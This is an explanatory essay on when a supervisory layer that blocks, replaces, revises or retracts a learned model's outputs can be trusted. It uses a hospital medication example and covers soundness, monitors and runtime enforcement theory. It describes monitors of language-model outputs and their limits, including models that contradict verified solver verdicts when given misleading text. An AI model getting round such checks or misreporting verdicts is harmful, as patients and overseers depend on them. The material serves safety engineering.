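# When to trust a supervisory layer that revises, retracts or blocks the outputs of a learned system

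## What a supervisory layer does, and what "sound" means

A supervisory layer, or supervisor, is software that checks the outputs of a learned system and can change or stop them. A learned system is a model whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote; large language models are the best-known kind. The supervisor works from human-written rules and deductions from them. An override is any act by which the supervisor blocks, replaces, revises or retracts an output.

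Supervisory layers are older than language models. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) counts firewalls, virtual machines and operating systems among the programs that watch other software and step in when it is about to break a security policy. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates in front of language-model agents. These agents send email, move money and edit files, and their mistakes may be impossible to undo.

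Much of the appeal of a supervisory layer is that people can read its rules and argue about them, which they cannot do with the billions of numbers inside a trained model. But an override replaces the model's judgement with another that can also be wrong, so trusting the supervisor takes more than good reasons to distrust the model.

### A hospital assistant

Take an invented case. On a hospital ward, a learned model reads each patient's notes and proposes medication orders, each with a drug, a dose and an interval. A supervisor stands between the model and the pharmacy. It keeps a store of sentences about the patient that it treats as true (the technical word is "beliefs", with no suggestion of a mind): allergies, current drugs, doses given so far that day. Most of these come from the hospital record, and the supervisor takes every allergy in the record to be a real one. Others come from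 the model, which extracts them from doctors' free-text notes. The supervisor has three rules:

- Allergy: if a patient is allergic to a class of drugs, no drug in that class is acceptable.
- Interaction: if a patient takes one drug from a listed dangerous pair, the other is not acceptable.
- Daily dose: if an order would push the day's total of a drug above its maximum, the order is not acceptable.

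The policy is the set of behaviours that the supervisor should allow. Here, it is that no patient receives a drug that would set off an allergy, react dangerously with another drug or exceed a safe daily dose. The rules are somebody's attempt to put this policy about patients in a form that a program can apply to a database, and they can allow an order that the policy forbids or block one that it allows. For the dose rule, the supervisor also has to keep track of earlier orders, because a single order doesn't show the day's total. Ray's payments assistant has a similar rule, a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient.

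*Blocking* an output means stopping it before it takes effect. Suppose a patient takes simvastatin for cholesterol and the model proposes clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can raise simvastatin to harmful levels in the blood. The interaction rule stops the order before it reaches the pharmacy.

A supervisor *replaces* an output when it puts a different one into effect. Suppose a model proposes 1 gram of paracetamol every four hours, or 6 grams a day, when the adult maximum is 4 grams. The supervisor sends 1 gram every six hours instead. The patient still gets pain relief, which a block would have denied. But someone has to write the method for choosing the substitute, and that method can have faults.

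The other two overrides act on things that the supervisor has already accepted. A supervisor *revises* when it accepts new information into a set of beliefs and removes what conflicts with it. For example, the model extracts the sentence "takes no blood thinner" from an admission note, and the supervisor stores it. That afternoon a pharmacist calls the family and enters warfarin, a blood thinner, as a current drug. The supervisor accepts the entry and removes the old sentence.

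To *retract* is to withdraw a belief or output already accepted, along with anything that depended only on it. In the morning, the supervisor accepted an order for ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in someone on warfarin, and an order for omeprazole to protect the stomach from the ibuprofen. The supervisor now has to retract the ibuprofen order. It also has to retract the omeprazole order, unless the patient needs omeprazole for reflux as well. Retraction cancels the order but doesn't undo the effects of the tablet the patient took at noon.

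### Deduction, consistency and completeness

An argument, in logic, is a collection of sentences of which one is the conclusion and the others are premises. When the model proposes amoxicillin, an antibiotic of the penicillin class, the supervisor's argument might run:

1. If a patient is allergic to penicillins, no penicillin is acceptable for that patient.
2. This patient is allergic to penicillins.
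3. Amoxicillin is a penicillin.
4. Therefore amoxicillin is not acceptable for this patient.

Deduction moves from premises to conclusion in small permitted steps. One such step, modus ponens, derives B from "if A then B" and A. Here it yields "no penicillin is acceptable for this patient", and a further step applies that general statement to amoxicillin. Each step depends only on the form of the sentences, not on pharmacology, so a computer can do it.

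The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) keeps two ideas apart here. A conclusion φ is *derivable* from premises Γ, written Γ ⊢ φ, when permitted steps lead from one to the other. The argument is *valid*, written Γ ⊨ φ, when no interpretation of its terms makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. The first idea concerns the handling of symbols and the second concerns truth. A logic is sound if whatever is derivable is also valid:

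Γ ⊢ φ implies Γ ⊨ φ.

A proof system is sound if everything its steps derive follows from the premises, and complete if its steps can derive everything that follows from them. Classical first-order logic, the standard system for statements with "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", is both sound and complete.

Completeness covers only what follows from the rules. If no rule mentions kidney function, even a supervisor with a complete logic will pass a dose that a failing kidney cannot clear.

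A set of sentences is consistent if no sentence can be derived from it along with its negation. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. Suppose the store holds both "takes warfarin" and "does not take warfarin". To prove any other sentence, such as "100 grams of paracetamol is acceptable", we can assume its negation. The store already contains a contradiction, and the rule for negation lets us reject any assumption from which a contradiction follows, so 100 grams is acceptable. The same steps prove that it is unacceptable. Paraconsistent logics don't allow every sentence to be derived from a contradiction. A supervisor that keeps classical logic has to remove one of the warfarin sentences, but the logic doesn't determine which, so the supervisor needs a separate rule for revising beliefs. Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth, since every sentence in a consistent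 store can be false.

### Three uses of one word

Engineers who build enforcers and monitors borrowed the word "sound" and use it for different things. Ligatti and colleagues call an enforcement mechanism sound when its observable outputs always obey the property it enforces. Ray defines soundness for agents similarly, requiring that the actions that take effect never violate the policy, whatever stream of actions the agent proposes. A supervisor that blocks every medication order meets this standard, but it leaves patients without medicine. Soundness is therefore usually paired with transparency, which requires that behaviour that already satisfies the policy pass unchanged.

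Monitors observe a system and give verdicts on its runs. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) calls a monitor *m* sound for a property *P* if, for every run *f* of the system, *f* satisfies *P* whenever *m* accepts it and violates *P* whenever *m* rejects it. The second condition rules out false alarms. Neither condition requires a verdict, so a monitor that never gives one is sound. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) extends the definition to systems where the timing of events matters.

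| What is "sound" | What has to be true | A useless case that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| A logic | Every conclusion follows from the premises | A logic that derives nothing |
| An enforcer | Everything that takes effect satisfies the policy | A supervisor that blocks every order |
| A monitor | Every verdict is correct, so no alarm is false | A monitor that never gives a verdict |

The last two rows are opposed because an enforcer's decision to let an order through counts as a guarantee about that order, while a monitor's lack of a report guarantees nothing.

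Smaragdakis's lecture slides on program analysis, *From Soundiness to Soundness*, give a general definition in which an analysis is sound if its claim implies the truth. But the slides note that the claim often exists only in the user's mind. If a tool lists bugs, the claim may be that the listed bugs are real, or that there are no others. Published definitions differ in the same way. Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* calls an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. The coding standard of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University swaps the two terms. NIST, the US standards agency, requires every finding of a sound analysis to be correct, whether "buggy" or "not buggy". Reid's notes on research papers point to two papers from the same 2005 workshop that interpret soundness completely differently.

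Meyer also gives the example of an analyser that wrongly decides a piece of code can never run. In a style checker, which only warns the programmer, that mistake is a false alarm and makes the tool incomplete. In a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the same mistake makes the tool unsound, because it removes something the program needed. A medication supervisor is closer to the compiler because it acts on what it flags.

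All these uses can occur in a single system. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied a loop in which a language model turns a question into a logical formula, a solver decides the formula, a checker confirms the solver's verdict, and a language model reports the result to the user. They apply "sound" to the solver, to the checker, to a monitor that raises no false alarm, and to an enforcer whose output always satisfies the property. To test the reporting step, they gave five open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters a verified verdict along with misleading text. In 61% of trials, the model's conclusion contradicted the verdict. In more than half of those failures, the model repeated the verdict correctly and then concluded the opposite. Much larger models may well do better, but not because the solver is sound, since its soundness covers only the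 verdict on the formula.

### Sound in one sense and not in another

Penicillin allergy illustrates the difference. The systematic review *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling of patients* reports that 5% to 15% of hospital patients say they have a penicillin allergy, and more than 90% of them turn out to have no confirmed allergy. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients labeled as allergic to penicillin and, generously, that these include every patient there who is truly allergic. If the model proposes amoxicillin for each of the 100 and no other rule would block the orders, the supervisor blocks them all because of the label.

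Its logic is sound, since each block follows from the premises. It also enforces the allergy policy soundly, since no allergic patient receives penicillin. But it is badly unsound as a monitor, because on the review's figures more than 90 of the 100 alarms are false blocks, meaning that they stopped an acceptable output. A stricter supervisor might block only when an allergy test has come back positive. If the test is reliable, that supervisor is sound as a monitor because it raises no false alarms, but it is unsound as an enforcer because it will commit misses, letting through orders for allergic patients whom nobody has tested.

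The hospital could also make the original supervisor sound in all three senses by restating the policy as "no penicillin for anyone with a penicillin label". That would not change what happens to any patient, so a claim of soundness is of little use to readers who don't know the policy behind it.

### How a valid deduction spoils a correct output

Philosophers also call a single argument "sound" when it is valid and all its premises are true (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Validity and Soundness*). This definition helps locate the fault when a conclusion is false, because a valid argument can still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false.

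A four-year-old taking penicillin gets a rash during a viral infection, and a doctor records an allergy. Forty years later the allergy is still on the patient's record when the patient gets pneumonia, and the model correctly proposes amoxicillin. The supervisor runs the four-line argument above. Its steps are valid, but premise 2 is false and so is the conclusion. The supervisor therefore blocks the correct treatment or replaces it with a second-choice antibiotic.

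Incorrect penicillin allergy labels are common. *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom* estimates that more than 3.5 million adults in England have one, and attributes many of these labels to clinicians who mistook symptoms of infection, or side effects unrelated to the immune system, for allergy. *Pharmacist-led penicillin allergy interventions and delabeling outcomes* also lists childhood intolerance and family history as causes, and notes that labels often stay in records for years without being verified. In *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy "safety alert" with beta-lactam medication history*, Olans, Witt and colleagues (2025) estimate that over 30 million patients in the United States would probably tolerate penicillin or a related antibiotic despite their label. They also report that substituting other antibiotics has repeatedly been associated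 with worse outcomes, including death. Patients with labels may differ from other patients in ways that explain this association, but it is still hard to regard the substitute as the safe default.

A doctor who cannot arrange a test that night might still reasonably defend the block, because a few of the labels are correct and a severe allergic reaction can kill. But that defense depends on the odds that a label is correct and on the harm each kind of mistake would do, and the supervisor's argument includes neither.

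A flawed argument can also land on a true conclusion. If the same patient took methotrexate, which penicillins can cause to build up in the body, stopping the amoxicillin might have been right for a reason that played no part in the deduction. So a good outcome does not vindicate the premises, just as a valid deduction does not guarantee the outcome. Someone who has to decide whether to rely on the hospital supervisor needs answers to several questions, starting with those premises:

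1. Do the rules, and the supervisor's reading of orders and records, match the world?
2. Can blocking and replacement enforce the policy at all?
3. When new information conflicts with stored beliefs, which beliefs should go?
4. When a belief goes, does the supervisor find every output that rested on it alone, and leave the others in place?
5. Where the outputs are a language model's answers to questions, does correction from an outside store of beliefs make them more accurate?
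6. Over all the cases that the supervisor handles, do its overrides remove more errors than they add?
7. Can an output come with evidence that a much simpler program is able to check?
8. What justifies trust in the supervisor's own reasoning, and does that trust survive a change to its rules?

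## Checking that the rules and the layer's reading of outputs match the world

A supervisor computes with symbols, and three translations connect those symbols to the ward. People turn facts about drugs and patients into rules and records. A program turns each output of the learned system, often ordinary prose, into claims the rules can apply to. Another program or a language model turns the supervisor's verdict into a message for a nurse or doctor. A mistake in any of these translations can harm a patient even when all the supervisor's deductions are correct.

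### What a certificate covers

Huang and Deng write their loop of language model and solver as a chain:

q → φ → (v, c) → v → a

Here q is the user's question, φ is that question written as a logical formula, v is the solver's verdict on φ, and a is the answer a language model writes to report v. The certificate c is evidence for v, and the checker tests c before the language model starts writing a.

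The verdict is either "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and a fixed decoding ρ turns it into an answer. Suppose a nurse asks whether a paracetamol order respects the daily maximum. The formula φ describes a violation, in which the doses total more than 4 grams in a day. ρ therefore maps "unsatisfiable" to "yes", because no violation is possible, and "satisfiable" to "no".

Huang and Deng make two assumptions:

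1. The formula and the decoding are faithful to the question, so that decoding the correct verdict on φ gives the true answer to q.
2. The solver decides φ correctly, and the checker accepts a certificate only when the verdict is correct.

Together, these assumptions imply that the decoded verdict is the true answer. The certificate supports only the second, because the checker receives φ, v and c but not the question or the message that the nurse reads.

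Suppose the learned model outputs the order "500 mg to 1 g of paracetamol every four to six hours". The translation step encodes the smallest dose at the longest interval, which comes to 2 grams a day. The solver proves that 2 grams is below the maximum, the checker accepts the certificate, and the supervisor allows the order. The proof is correct for the encoded dose, but it doesn't cover a nurse who follows the same order by giving 1 gram every four hours, which comes to 6 grams a day.

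### Catching a wrong message

The last step can fail too. Huang and Deng provoked reversals with misleading text, and warnings in the narrating model's instructions made these reversals rarer but did not eliminate them.

Suppose the verified verdict is that an order exceeds the maximum. The message to the nurse might restate this correctly but add that the order is safe to give. A monitor that compares only the restated verdict with the verified one will pass that message. If the message instead reads "within the maximum, safe to give", a monitor that looks only for contradictions inside the message will pass it. Huang and Deng prove that a monitor can catch every reversed conclusion without false alarms only if it compares the message's conclusion with ρ(v), the conclusion that follows from the verified verdict.

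They then prove that such a monitor exists exactly when a sound enforcer does. The enforcer here is a program that delivers its own conclusion, whatever the language model wrote, and it is sound if that conclusion is always correct. The proof builds each program from the other:

- The question has two possible answers. A monitor that rejects the wrong one and accepts the right one has to determine ρ(v), and a program that prints ρ(v) is a sound enforcer.
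- A sound enforcer prints ρ(v) for every message. A program that compares this value with the message's conclusion, and rejects the message if they differ, is the monitor.

The result depends on the enforcer having to answer. Otherwise, an enforcer could be sound without computing anything by withholding every message, like the supervisor that blocks every order.

A hospital therefore doesn't need the language model's conclusion. Software that can detect every wrong conclusion already has the right one, and it can print that from a fixed template, such as "Blocked: this order exceeds the daily maximum." This works only when the software's check determines the whole answer, as it does when the question is whether an order exceeds the maximum. If the question is what the patient should have instead, the check doesn't determine the answer, and a filter on the model's reply can't guarantee that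 the reply is correct.

### A check that passed before the edit

A faithful translation can also go out of date. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe an AI agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The agent's context still contains the message "passed", which is still true of the earlier draft but gives no reason to treat the edited one as ready.

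Alglave and Cousot set out when a system may rely on a message in order to act, which they call justified reliance. It requires:

- *Support.* Accepted knowledge of the domain implies the claim and doesn't also imply its negation. The same holds for the sources that the system consulted, and those sources support this particular claim.
- *Current evidence.* Where the policy demands evidence for a claim, an event on record (a check, for example) establishes it, and no later event has invalidated that evidence.
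- *Authority.* The record contains every permission that the action needs.

The policy must also permit the change that the action would make.

In the worked case, a draft is ready if its picture passes, its form is complete and Oma has confirmed it. All three hold for the first draft, so the agent may mark it ready. After an edit produces a second draft, a component proposes to mark that one ready too, citing events that concern the first. The proposal lacks support because nothing implies that the second draft's form is complete or that Oma has confirmed it. It lacks valid evidence because the edit invalidated the form check and no event on record concerns the new draft. It lacks authority because Oma confirmed only the first draft. A search for contradictions would have found none, since "the first draft was ready" is consistent with "the current draft is the second one".

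In a hospital, a doctor might change an order from 500 mg to 1 gram after the supervisor has approved it. If the pharmacy's software checks only that an approval exists, nobody checks the new dose. An approval should therefore identify the exact order and the version of the patient's record that the supervisor read. But records on a ward change all day, and someone has to decide which changes void which approvals. If every new blood-pressure reading voids the allergy check, the supervisor will mostly repeat checks it has already done. But if only a change to the allergy list voids it, the old approval will stay in force even after someone mentions an allergy in a new free-text note.

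In Alglave and Cousot's framework, the people who build the application have to supply that decision, along with the domain knowledge, the meaning of each message and the policy. The guarantee is conditional on all of these inputs, much as Huang and Deng's is conditional on a faithful formula.

### Cases that look the same to the supervisor

Some mistakes remain even when the rules are right and the evidence is current. Alglave and Cousot consider a set R of possible worlds, meaning all the situations that the system might be in. In a world w, the supervisor observes obs(w), and A(w) is true if the proposed action is acceptable there. A guard is any method that accepts or rejects on the basis of the observation alone. It is sound if it accepts only in worlds where A(w) is true. They define one guard in particular:

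g\*(o) accepts exactly when A(w) is true for every w in R with obs(w) = o.

This guard is sound by construction and is the most permissive sound guard. If any other sound guard accepts an observation o, the action must be acceptable in every world that produces o, so g\* also accepts o.

Their theorem is that a guard can accept all the acceptable cases and no others if and only if worlds with the same observation always require the same decision. A guard has to treat two worlds with the same observation alike, so if one requires acceptance and the other rejection, it gets one of them wrong. Conversely, if worlds with the same observation always require the same decision, g\* makes that decision for each observation.

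Two patients have pneumonia, and the model proposes amoxicillin for both. Their notes and records are identical and list no allergy. One patient has no allergy, but the other had a severe reaction to penicillin abroad that nobody recorded. The supervisor can allow both orders and commit a miss, or block both and commit a false block. Better rules, a faster solver or a more capable model reading the same notes won't help. The hospital needs new information, which it could get by asking the patient, but even that fails if the patient is unconscious or has forgotten the reaction.

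Under the theorem, if an unrecorded allergy is always possible, a sound guard must block penicillin for every patient whose allergy status nobody has established. A designer can make the guard both sound and useful on paper by leaving unrecorded allergies out of R, but this assumes that the allergy records are complete. Alglave and Cousot prove that adding worlds to R can only remove acceptances, so anyone who reads a claim of soundness should ask which worlds the designer left out. A designer can instead give up soundness in this sense and accept a small rate of misses, which requires the error-rate calculations in a later section.

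By the same reasoning, the supervisor may give the doctor a reason for rejecting an order only if that reason is true in every world that matches the supervisor's observations. For our two patients, it may withhold permission, but it may not report that the order breaks the allergy rule, because that is false for one of them.

Extra observations take time and money, so a hospital wants to collect as few as possible. A set of observations is sufficient if any two worlds that call for opposite decisions differ in at least one of those observations. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is easy when all the worlds are listed, but finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

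### How faithfully models turn language into logic

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares chatbots' answers with a company's written policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reported that the service exceeds 99% soundness. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the details behind that figure.

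Language models translate the policy document into variables and rules, which people can then correct. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations and, if all three agree, tests whether the conclusion follows from the rules and premises. The service approves the answer as "valid" only if the conclusion follows.

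One of their examples shows what the solver adds. A visitor over 65 has $35.40 and asks whether that will pay for a park visit in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. Admission is $37.50, and with a 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the total is $35.75. But the visitor can also buy $15 of park credit for $9. Using credit cuts the discount to 25%, which raises the price before tax to $38.13. After applying the credit and including the $9 paid for it, the visitor spends $32.13, or $35.34 with tax. The solver found this option, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both missed it.

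The result still depends on the translation. The policy applies the tax to "the final expense", and the translated rules apply it to what the visitor spends. If "the final expense" meant the admission fee, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot would have been right.

An and colleagues' main test used 377 correct answers to questions about policy documents and 186 answers that the service should not approve. They made most of the 186 by removing or contradicting conditions in correct answers. Nobody corrected the translated rules beforehand. They tested each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

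| Method | Bad answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that all agree, plus solver | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| One translation, plus solver | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges that all agree, no solver | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| LINC, an earlier system that translates and proves | 1 | 75 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

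"Soundness" here is one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by *all* decisions, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining, but defend it because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. A person who has just read the word "valid" needs the figure in the last column, which is about one in eighteen. The service also approved only 15% of the correct answers. LINC did better on soundness largely by approving even less, and it failed to produce a usable formula in 696 of the 1,689 runs.

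One translation with a solver did about as well as three judges with no solver, so most of the service's advantage over the judges seems to come from discarding cases where the translations disagree. All these figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and An and colleagues expect translation to improve as models do.

On an airline's refund policy, several hours of correcting the rules by hand raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44, and cut the number of wrong answers approved from 2 to 0 out of 18. That is 100% soundness, but the test had only 62 items, and only about a third of them were new to the people who had corrected the rules.

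Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, require less than an exact translation. A formula that a supervisor enforces has to be *sufficient* for what its author meant, so that anything satisfying the formula is acceptable. A formula that somebody relies on as an assumption has to be *necessary*, so that it is true whenever the condition its author meant is true.

The rule "no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day" can be translated into a formula that limits the total between midnight and midnight, or a stricter one that limits the total in any 24 hours. If the doctors meant any 24 hours, the first formula is not sufficient, because it allows 3 grams late in the evening and 3 more after midnight. The stricter formula is sufficient on both readings. Acar and Goldweber's method also produces a formula, the ambiguity residue, that describes exactly the situations the candidate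 translations leave undecided. Here these would include the 6 grams around midnight, a good case to put to a doctor.

In their method, a language model writes several candidate formulas and a solver sorts them from strict to lax. At each step toward a laxer formula, a second model checks only whether the extra cases allowed by that formula still satisfy the original statement. Wrongly rejecting those cases leaves the rule stricter than necessary, while wrongly accepting them can let violations through.

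Experts judged the results for 20 security requirements at Amazon. The method made no unsafe choices, compared with 5 when the most common translation was chosen and 2 when a model picked the most consistent one. Without the sorting, the same model made 5 unsafe choices and rejected every candidate in another 6 cases. The sample is small, though, and a method that failed one time in ten would still pass all 20 cases about 12% of the time. On 152 further statements, the researchers inspected only the choices that another language model had flagged, and confirmed that 3 were unsafe.

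A sufficient formula can also be useless: "false", which no order satisfies, is sufficient for any policy.

The test data also have problems. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates requirements about sequences of events into temporal logic, removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system then reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on the two most strictly filtered sets. On real laws, the main obstacle was that the logic had no symbols for some of what the laws mention. A medication supervisor with no symbol for pregnancy would have the same trouble with a warning about pregnant patients.

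### Sound by its own rules

Each of these measurements needs a standard of correctness. The supervisor's own rules are the easiest standard to use, because a program can then do the scoring. Michael (2014), in *Simultaneous Learning and Prediction*, argues that when the rules are only approximately correct, inferences should agree with the underlying truth, which Michael calls an ideal knowledge base, rather than with the rules.

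Michael's example is a medical record with seven numerical entries, two of which are missing. The true values of the missing entries are x₃ = 5 and x₆ = −7, and the record does contain x₅ = 4 and x₇ = 9. A doctor has these two rules, among others:

- x₃ = √x₅ + √x₇
- x₆ = x₃ − x₅/2

If the doctor applies both rules to the original record, the first gives 2 + 3 = 5, which is correct, and the second gives nothing because x₃ is missing. If the doctor applies them one after the other, the second rule can use the new x₃ and gives 5 − 2 = 3. The record is now complete, and 3 is what the rules imply, but the patient's true value is −7.

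The second procedure is better by the standard of the rules, because it draws every conclusion available, but it has put a false number into the patient's record. Michael proves that letting rules build on each other's results can still, in some situations, give a better combination of soundness and completeness than any single layer of rules could. But if a supervisor infers a patient's kidney function and then uses the inference to check a dose, its final result needs to be tested against real patients, because testing each rule separately won't show how their errors combine.

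The same problem appears when a system revises its answers using feedback from its own checker. An and colleagues gave the service's objections to a language model, which rewrote rejected answers up to ten times, and the number of approved answers rose from 55 to 123. Three language-model judges also assessed the final answers, and by their standard the service's soundness was only 89.9%. Those judges had rejected about two-thirds of the correct answers in the main test, so their errors may explain much of the disagreement. Still, the rise in approvals shows only that more answers satisfy the checker.

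*RAISE* (2026), on generating access-control policies, checks the two standards separately. A solver proves that each policy satisfies a formal plan derived from the written requirement. Language models and then people review samples to check whether the plan matches the requirement.

### Tests that expose a bad translation

Concrete cases are a good place to start, because a doctor who can't read a formula can still judge an example. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes Semantic Self-Verification, in which a language model generates concrete instances of a problem and a solver checks the general formula against them. For the dose rule, one instance could be 6 grams around midnight. But a model that misread the rule may misread the examples in the same way, so a person who hasn't seen the formula should write some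 of them.

The solver can also generate the cases. In An and colleagues' service, it finds situations that the rules allow or forbid, and a person marks the ones that look wrong. No language model translates these cases, so any error must be in the rules, not in the reading of an answer.

Contradictions can also reveal errors in how a policy was translated into rules. The airline's policy first stated that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later listed exceptions, including denied boarding. The translation turned both into rules without linking the exceptions to the general rule. When a test question described a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding, the service reported that the premises were impossible and displayed the two conflicting rules. The same mistake could occur in a medication supervisor if "never give this drug in pregnancy" had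 an exception twenty pages later.

Another test is to translate the same text twice and compare the results. *SymDiag* (2026) does this for each step of a language model's reasoning, using one direct translation and one critical restatement. It flags any step where the two are incompatible, which helps to separate mistakes in the reasoning from mistakes in the translation. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models can misread the text in the same way, for example by taking "500 mg to 1 g" to mean 500 mg.

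A supervisor needs a separate outcome for text it can't translate. *VeriCoT* (2025), which also checks language models' reasoning, first tries to add the missing vocabulary. After three failures, it marks the step as untranslatable or discards the premise it was trying to translate. On a ward, discarding a premise such as "the patient is pregnant" would be dangerous. If a medication supervisor can't translate a premise, it should send the order to a pharmacist instead.

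Another test is whether the translation has lost any distinctions. Alglave and Cousot describe an app that stores "candidate picture" and "checked picture" under the single status "picture present". Under its rules, any picture the app has seen is a candidate, and any checked picture is usable. With both stored under the same status, the app can conclude that a picture is usable merely because it has seen one. Hospital records lose a similar distinction when one allergy field holds both "patient reports a reaction" and "test confirmed an allergy".

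The test replaces each rule's premises with claims that the record stores as the same thing, then checks whether the original rules still support an equivalent conclusion. If the record stores a confirmed allergy and a reported reaction as the same thing, the rule "A confirmed allergy makes penicillin unacceptable" fails, because a reported reaction doesn't support that conclusion. A program can run every such substitution for a finite set of rules.

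None of these tests involves a patient, so they can't reveal that a correctly translated record is false. To find false records, the hospital has to give allergy tests to a sample of the patients whose records list a penicillin allergy and count how many are allergic. This sample wouldn't reveal unrecorded allergies, so the hospital would also have to follow up patients whose penicillin orders the supervisor allowed.

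## Finding out which policies blocking and replacement can enforce

Even if the hospital has corrected its rules and records and the supervisor reads every order correctly, a supervisor that works by blocking orders cannot enforce some policies. There may be no particular moment at which a violation can be detected, or it may be detectable only after blocking has stopped being useful. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which policies these are, and much depends on whether the supervisor can delay an action.

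### Traces and bad prefixes

A *trace* is a sequence of actions in the order in which they take effect, and a *prefix* is any initial segment of a trace. The theory usually treats complete traces as infinite, because a ward keeps issuing orders indefinitely. A policy P is the set of acceptable traces.

A finite prefix is *bad* for P if none of its continuations belongs to P. If the maximum is 4 grams of paracetamol a day, then 3 grams followed by 2 grams on the same day is a bad prefix, because no later order can lower the total. P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P has a bad prefix, so that every violation becomes certain at some point in the trace.

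For a *liveness property*, by contrast, every finite prefix has at least one acceptable continuation. An example is the policy that every sedative order must eventually be followed by a check, in which a nurse looks at the patient's breathing. However long a sedated patient has waited, the next action could still be the check, so no prefix is bad. The policy exists to keep patients safe, but it isn't a safety property in the technical sense.

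Let S be the stream of actions that the learned system proposes, and g(S) the trace that takes effect under a supervisor g. In this notation, the two standards of enforcement from the first section are:

- *Sound:* for every S, the trace g(S) satisfies P. If the supervisor blocks everything from some point on, g(S) is finite, and it must not contain a bad prefix.
- *Transparent:* if S satisfies P, then at every step the actions that have taken effect are exactly the ones proposed so far.

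### What halting can enforce

The simplest supervisors watch a running program and halt it just before it breaks the policy. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that they can enforce only safety properties. His argument starts from the fact that they can base their decisions only on the run so far.

Supervisors judge only one run at a time, so they cannot enforce a policy that compares runs, such as "the dose must not depend on how the patient is insured". Whether an order for 500 mg complies depends on what the model would have proposed for the same patient with different insurance. The hospital would have to enforce something stricter instead, such as "the model never opens the insurance record". A halting supervisor also cannot let an unacceptable run continue in the hope that later steps will repair it, since the run might end first. If it rejects a run, it must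 do so after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A supervisor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop acting.

The supervisor can't enforce some safety properties either. "No patient in severe pain waits more than 30 minutes for relief" is a safety property, since a 31-minute wait is a bad prefix. But the supervisor can't stop time, and blocking orders only makes the wait longer. In Schneider's version, a computer user waits for a resource. Halting the program can enforce a limit measured in program steps instead of seconds, because a halted program takes no more steps. A hospital can't use this approach because it can't halt an illness.

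Several halting supervisors running side by side enforce all their policies together, so the hospital could write and test the allergy, interaction and dose rules separately. This doesn't hold for supervisors that replace orders, because a substitute that satisfies the dose rule may break the interaction rule, so a supervisor has to check each substitute against all three rules before sending it.

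### Holding an order back

Ligatti and colleagues showed that a supervisor can enforce more if it can suppress actions and insert actions of its own. They model such supervisors as *edit automata*, machines that read each proposed action, update an internal state, and output an action or nothing. For the sedative policy, an edit automaton could work like this:

1. When the model proposes a sedative, the automaton stores the order and outputs nothing.
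2. It also stores whatever the model proposes next, to keep everything in sequence.
3. When the model proposes a check, the automaton outputs the stored orders one by one, and then the check.
4. If no check ever comes, the stored orders never take effect.

The output always satisfies the policy. If the proposed stream of actions already satisfies it, every action comes out eventually and in the original order. Ligatti and colleagues count this as transparent because they compare the whole output with the whole input and disregard delay, but it is not transparent under the step-by-step definition above.

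They proved that edit automata can enforce any reasonable *infinite renewal property*, a policy that accepts an infinite trace exactly when it accepts infinitely many of the trace's prefixes. Under the sedative policy, a prefix is acceptable when every sedative in it has had its check, and the automaton empties its store each time the input reaches such a prefix. The renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties, and some policies that are neither.

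On a ward, this extra power is hard to use. A patient who needs sedation before a breathing tube goes in can't wait for the model to propose a check. Worse, the model may propose the check only once the record shows that the patient has had the sedative. Each then depends on the other, so the patient gets neither. Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *Runtime Consultants*, observe that buffering, suppressing or delaying actions is often infeasible in reactive systems, which interact continuously with their surroundings.

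### When an action can't be taken back

Ray works out which policies a supervisor can still enforce when it must decide on each action immediately and the action is irreversible. Ray's *gate* allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect. It decides based on the proposal, the actions that have already taken effect, and a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether an order is for a sedative. The theorem assumes these facts are correct; Ray handles errors in them with separate statistical results.

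The theorem is that a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if two conditions hold (setting aside the policy that accepts nothing at all):

- The policy is a safety property.
- A program can always decide whether a finite history contains a bad prefix.

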